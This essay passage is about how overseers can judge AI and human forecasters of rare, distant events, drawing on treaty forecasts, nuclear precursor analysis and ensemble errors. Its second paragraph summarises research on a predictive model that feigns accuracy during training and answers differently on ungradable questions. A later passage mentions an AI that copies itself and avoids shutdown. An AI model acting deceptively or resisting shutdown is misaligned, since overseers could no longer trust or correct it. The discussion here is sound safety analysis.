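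*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) raises a related doubt about language models, which learn from text written in the past. A model asked about 2050 may predict what an author today would write about 2050 rather than what will happen then. Hubinger and colleagues found that an OpenAI model, long since superseded, often judged newspaper articles to be fake if they carried a date after 2022, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Developers could train a model on text in date order, so that it always has to predict what comes next. But the model would mostly practise over short gaps, which Hubinger and colleagues think makes it less likely to succeed over long ones.

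A model could also be deceptive. It might have some other goal and predict accurately during training only because that helps it stay in use. It could then answer differently on questions that don't affect its score. It could easily recognise many of these, because a question about 2100 includes the date.

Hubinger and colleagues think deception is less likely in a model trained to predict than in most other AI systems. They argue that training tends to produce deception when the intended goal is complicated and some other goal is simpler. Satisfying human preferences is a complicated goal, whereas predicting the next word is a very simple one for a model that already has a good picture of the world. However, the model also has to represent how people collected its data and what would count as data in new situations, which a deceptive model could do without. They therefore don't rule deception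 out, and hope that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings can address the remaining risk.

Their argument mainly concerns models trained only to predict text. The leading AI forecasters of 2026 are mostly general-purpose models that developers have trained further and given search and other tools, so the argument covers only part of what shaped their behavior.

### A treaty forecast that its reader set aside

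In July 2026 the writer Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen gave 2.2%. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that his movement was putting its money and energy into getting such a treaty. He set the forecasts aside because the question seemed unlike the ones AI forecasters are known to be good at, and because AI experts had done better than superforecasters at predicting AI. He admitted it looked bad to reject the forecasts the first time they challenged his views.

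The treaty is an unusual event, but in the same essay Alexander also asked both systems about another distant and unusual prospect, that respiratory infections such as colds would be half as common by 2040. The systems gave 7% and 8.8%, a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, and Alexander found the agreement encouraging. An overseer who objects to novelty only when the answer is unwelcome will learn nothing from unwelcome forecasts of unusual events.

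The experts' better record on AI is also less relevant than it seems, because it mainly concerns what AI systems can do, and a treaty depends on two governments. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known forecast Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The forecast's technical predictions held up, but its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. That is one forecaster's record, but it counts against assuming that skill at predicting technology extends to diplomacy. Faster AI progress might still frighten governments into a treaty, so if AI forecasters underestimate that progress, they may also underestimate the chance of a treaty. That would be a reason to adjust their figure upwards.

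An overseer can make that adjustment without ignoring the forecast. Suppose Alexander's own estimate was 10%, and he thought there was a 70% chance that the AI forecasters were as reliable on this question as on others. He could give their 1% a weight of 0.7 and his 10% a weight of 0.3, for a combined estimate of 3.7%. He would stay at 10% only if he gave their forecast no weight.

An overseer can reasonably reject a forecast completely if they decided in advance which kinds of question the predictor couldn't handle, preferably because it had failed on gradable questions of the same kind. Alexander's essay doesn't offer such evidence for treaties. But he didn't need to reject the forecast to keep campaigning. A campaigner needs to know how much the campaign will change the chance of success. Raising it from 1% to 2% could be well worth the money if the treaty would prevent a catastrophe.

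### Near misses and component failures

Nuclear engineers also have too few disasters to learn from, so they study the smaller failures that lead to them. They break an accident into steps and estimate the chance of each. If a cooling pump fails one time in 100 when needed, and so does its backup, both should fail one time in 10,000. Engineers can test the pumps directly, and testing 28 of them every month for a year gives 336 results, about as many as it takes to tell a 1% failure rate from a 0.1% rate.

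Multiplying the pumps' failure rates is less reliable than testing each pump. Suppose one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood. The pumps will then fail together about one time in 1,000, ten times as often as calculated. Testing each pump separately wouldn't reveal this.

In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's accident precursor programme, which began in 1979, analysts take real incidents and estimate the chance that each would have gone on to damage the reactor's core, given what had already failed. They count an incident as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million. Ten incidents in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 500 chance of core damage, would suggest one core-damage accident every 50,000 reactor-years.

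An overseer could use this approach to grade a disaster predictor on its forecasts of precursors, which are much more common than disasters. A rise in precursors would also give a warning before anyone was hurt. But the 1 in 500 still comes from a model of the reactor, so the overseer still can't grade that part of the forecast.

The approach suits reactors because engineers largely agree on what has to fail before the core melts, but no such agreement exists for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people, most of them experts, to look for nearer events that would inform estimates of long-run AI risk. In a separate project, it brought together 22 people who disagreed about that risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Both groups looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would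 change their minds.

The participants found little that would close the gap between them. Karger tells Rodriguez and Harris that the gap was initially about 25 percentage points, and that the participants expected the best question to close it by about one point. He doesn't blame a lack of effort, since they had spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and understood each other's arguments. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. They also gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a broad set of AI disasters over the next 1,000 years. They disagreed mainly about timing, and near-term events may reveal little about that.

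One of their questions still worked somewhat like a precursor. It was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought there was about a 1% chance of this by 2030, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they should lower their estimate only to about 0.09% if it doesn't happen. They will therefore probably learn almost nothing from the question, but they have recorded which answer would substantially change their estimate. A government could similarly decide in advance how it would respond to such a finding.

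### How quickly does skill fade?

An overseer can measure how fast a predictor's skill declines as it forecasts further ahead, rather than assume that short-term skill carries over to the long term. A predictor might be 40% better than a baseline at one month, 30% better at six months and 20% better at two years. A steep decline would be a good reason to distrust its 20-year forecasts. A gradual decline would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show how accurate the predictor is beyond the longest horizon tested.

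We have very little evidence so far about long-range forecasting, even by people. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) considers superforecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions. They earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within two years. The tournament should eventually help, because the same people forecast for 2024, 2030 and 2050, but the next large group of answers won't arrive until 2030. Repeating this for an AI system would take just as long.

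Researchers could get answers sooner by training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it about 2020. This would test its forecasts 30 years ahead, on questions that no one could have graded in 1990. As in any backtest, the answers could leak, and the researchers would have to avoid choosing questions just because they know something interesting happened. The model would also be trained on far less text than current systems, so its results might not apply to them.

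Overseers should measure how unfamiliar questions affect a forecaster's accuracy separately from how distance in time affects it. The hurricane model trained without strong storms was as accurate as the others on ordinary weather but failed on Category 5 storms, even when forecasting only days ahead. For world events, testers could withhold a category such as coups or bank failures from a forecaster's training, then test the forecaster on it. They could also vary the form of the question, for example by making it conditional. Alexander reports that experts expect AI systems to improve gradually at conditional questions, so overseers should keep tracking the gap in accuracy between conditional and ordinary forecasts.

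### Asking several predictors

A second predictor is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two predictors each have a 10% chance of badly underestimating a danger. If their errors are independent, both will underestimate it only 1% of the time. If half of each predictor's errors come from a shared cause, such as the same gap in their training data, both will underestimate it about 5% of the time. FutureSearch and Preseen gave similar answers about the treaty, but AI forecasters usually rely on one of a few leading language models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters would be.

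Taking the median of the tournament participants' short-run forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, because many individual errors cancelled out. But it couldn't correct errors that nearly everyone shared. For the Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3% and the experts' 8.6% were both too low, and the midpoint between them is still only about 5%.

An overseer therefore gains more from a predictor that works differently than from another of the same kind. For example, the overseer could compare a language model's forecast with an estimate built up from component failures. If the two differ by a factor of 100, the overseer can ask which step accounts for the difference and may be able to test it.

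### Decisions that allow for a wrong forecast

The overseer may be able to decide whether to act without knowing which forecast is right. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 million and halves the risk of an accident that would cost $10 billion. If the risk is 1%, the measure prevents an expected loss of $50 million, and if the risk is 0.1%, it prevents an expected loss of $5 million. Both amounts exceed the cost of the measure, so it is worth buying under either forecast.

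If the accident would cost only $1 billion, the two forecasts lead to different decisions. The measure reduces the expected loss by $5 million if the risk is 1% and by $0.5 million if it is 0.1%. Buying the measure wastes $0.5 million if the lower forecast is right, and not buying it loses $4 million if the higher one is. An overseer who can't choose between the forecasts should buy the measure, but one who is at least 90% confident in the lower forecast should not.

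The tournament's participants disagreed much less about which threats to prioritize than about how likely those threats were. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. A funder can use these answers to decide where to spend the next dollar, but not how much to spend in total, because that depends on the size of the risk.

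Doubts about the predictor also limit how much reassurance it can give. Suppose it puts the risk of an accident at one in a million, but the overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that its reasoning is badly wrong, in which case the risk might be one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about 1 in 91,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. An even lower estimate from the same predictor would barely change that figure. The overseer would reduce the risk more by checking the reasoning, or by adding a safeguard that works even if the reasoning is wrong.

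Delay can be such a safeguard if waiting does little harm and the action is hard to reverse. An operator can run a new system at a small scale first and expand only while the number of precursors stays low. But waiting is sometimes dangerous. If a new vaccine could stop a pandemic but carries a small risk of causing a disaster, either withholding or releasing it could lead to millions of deaths. The overseer has to compare two small probabilities and may have no record showing which is larger.
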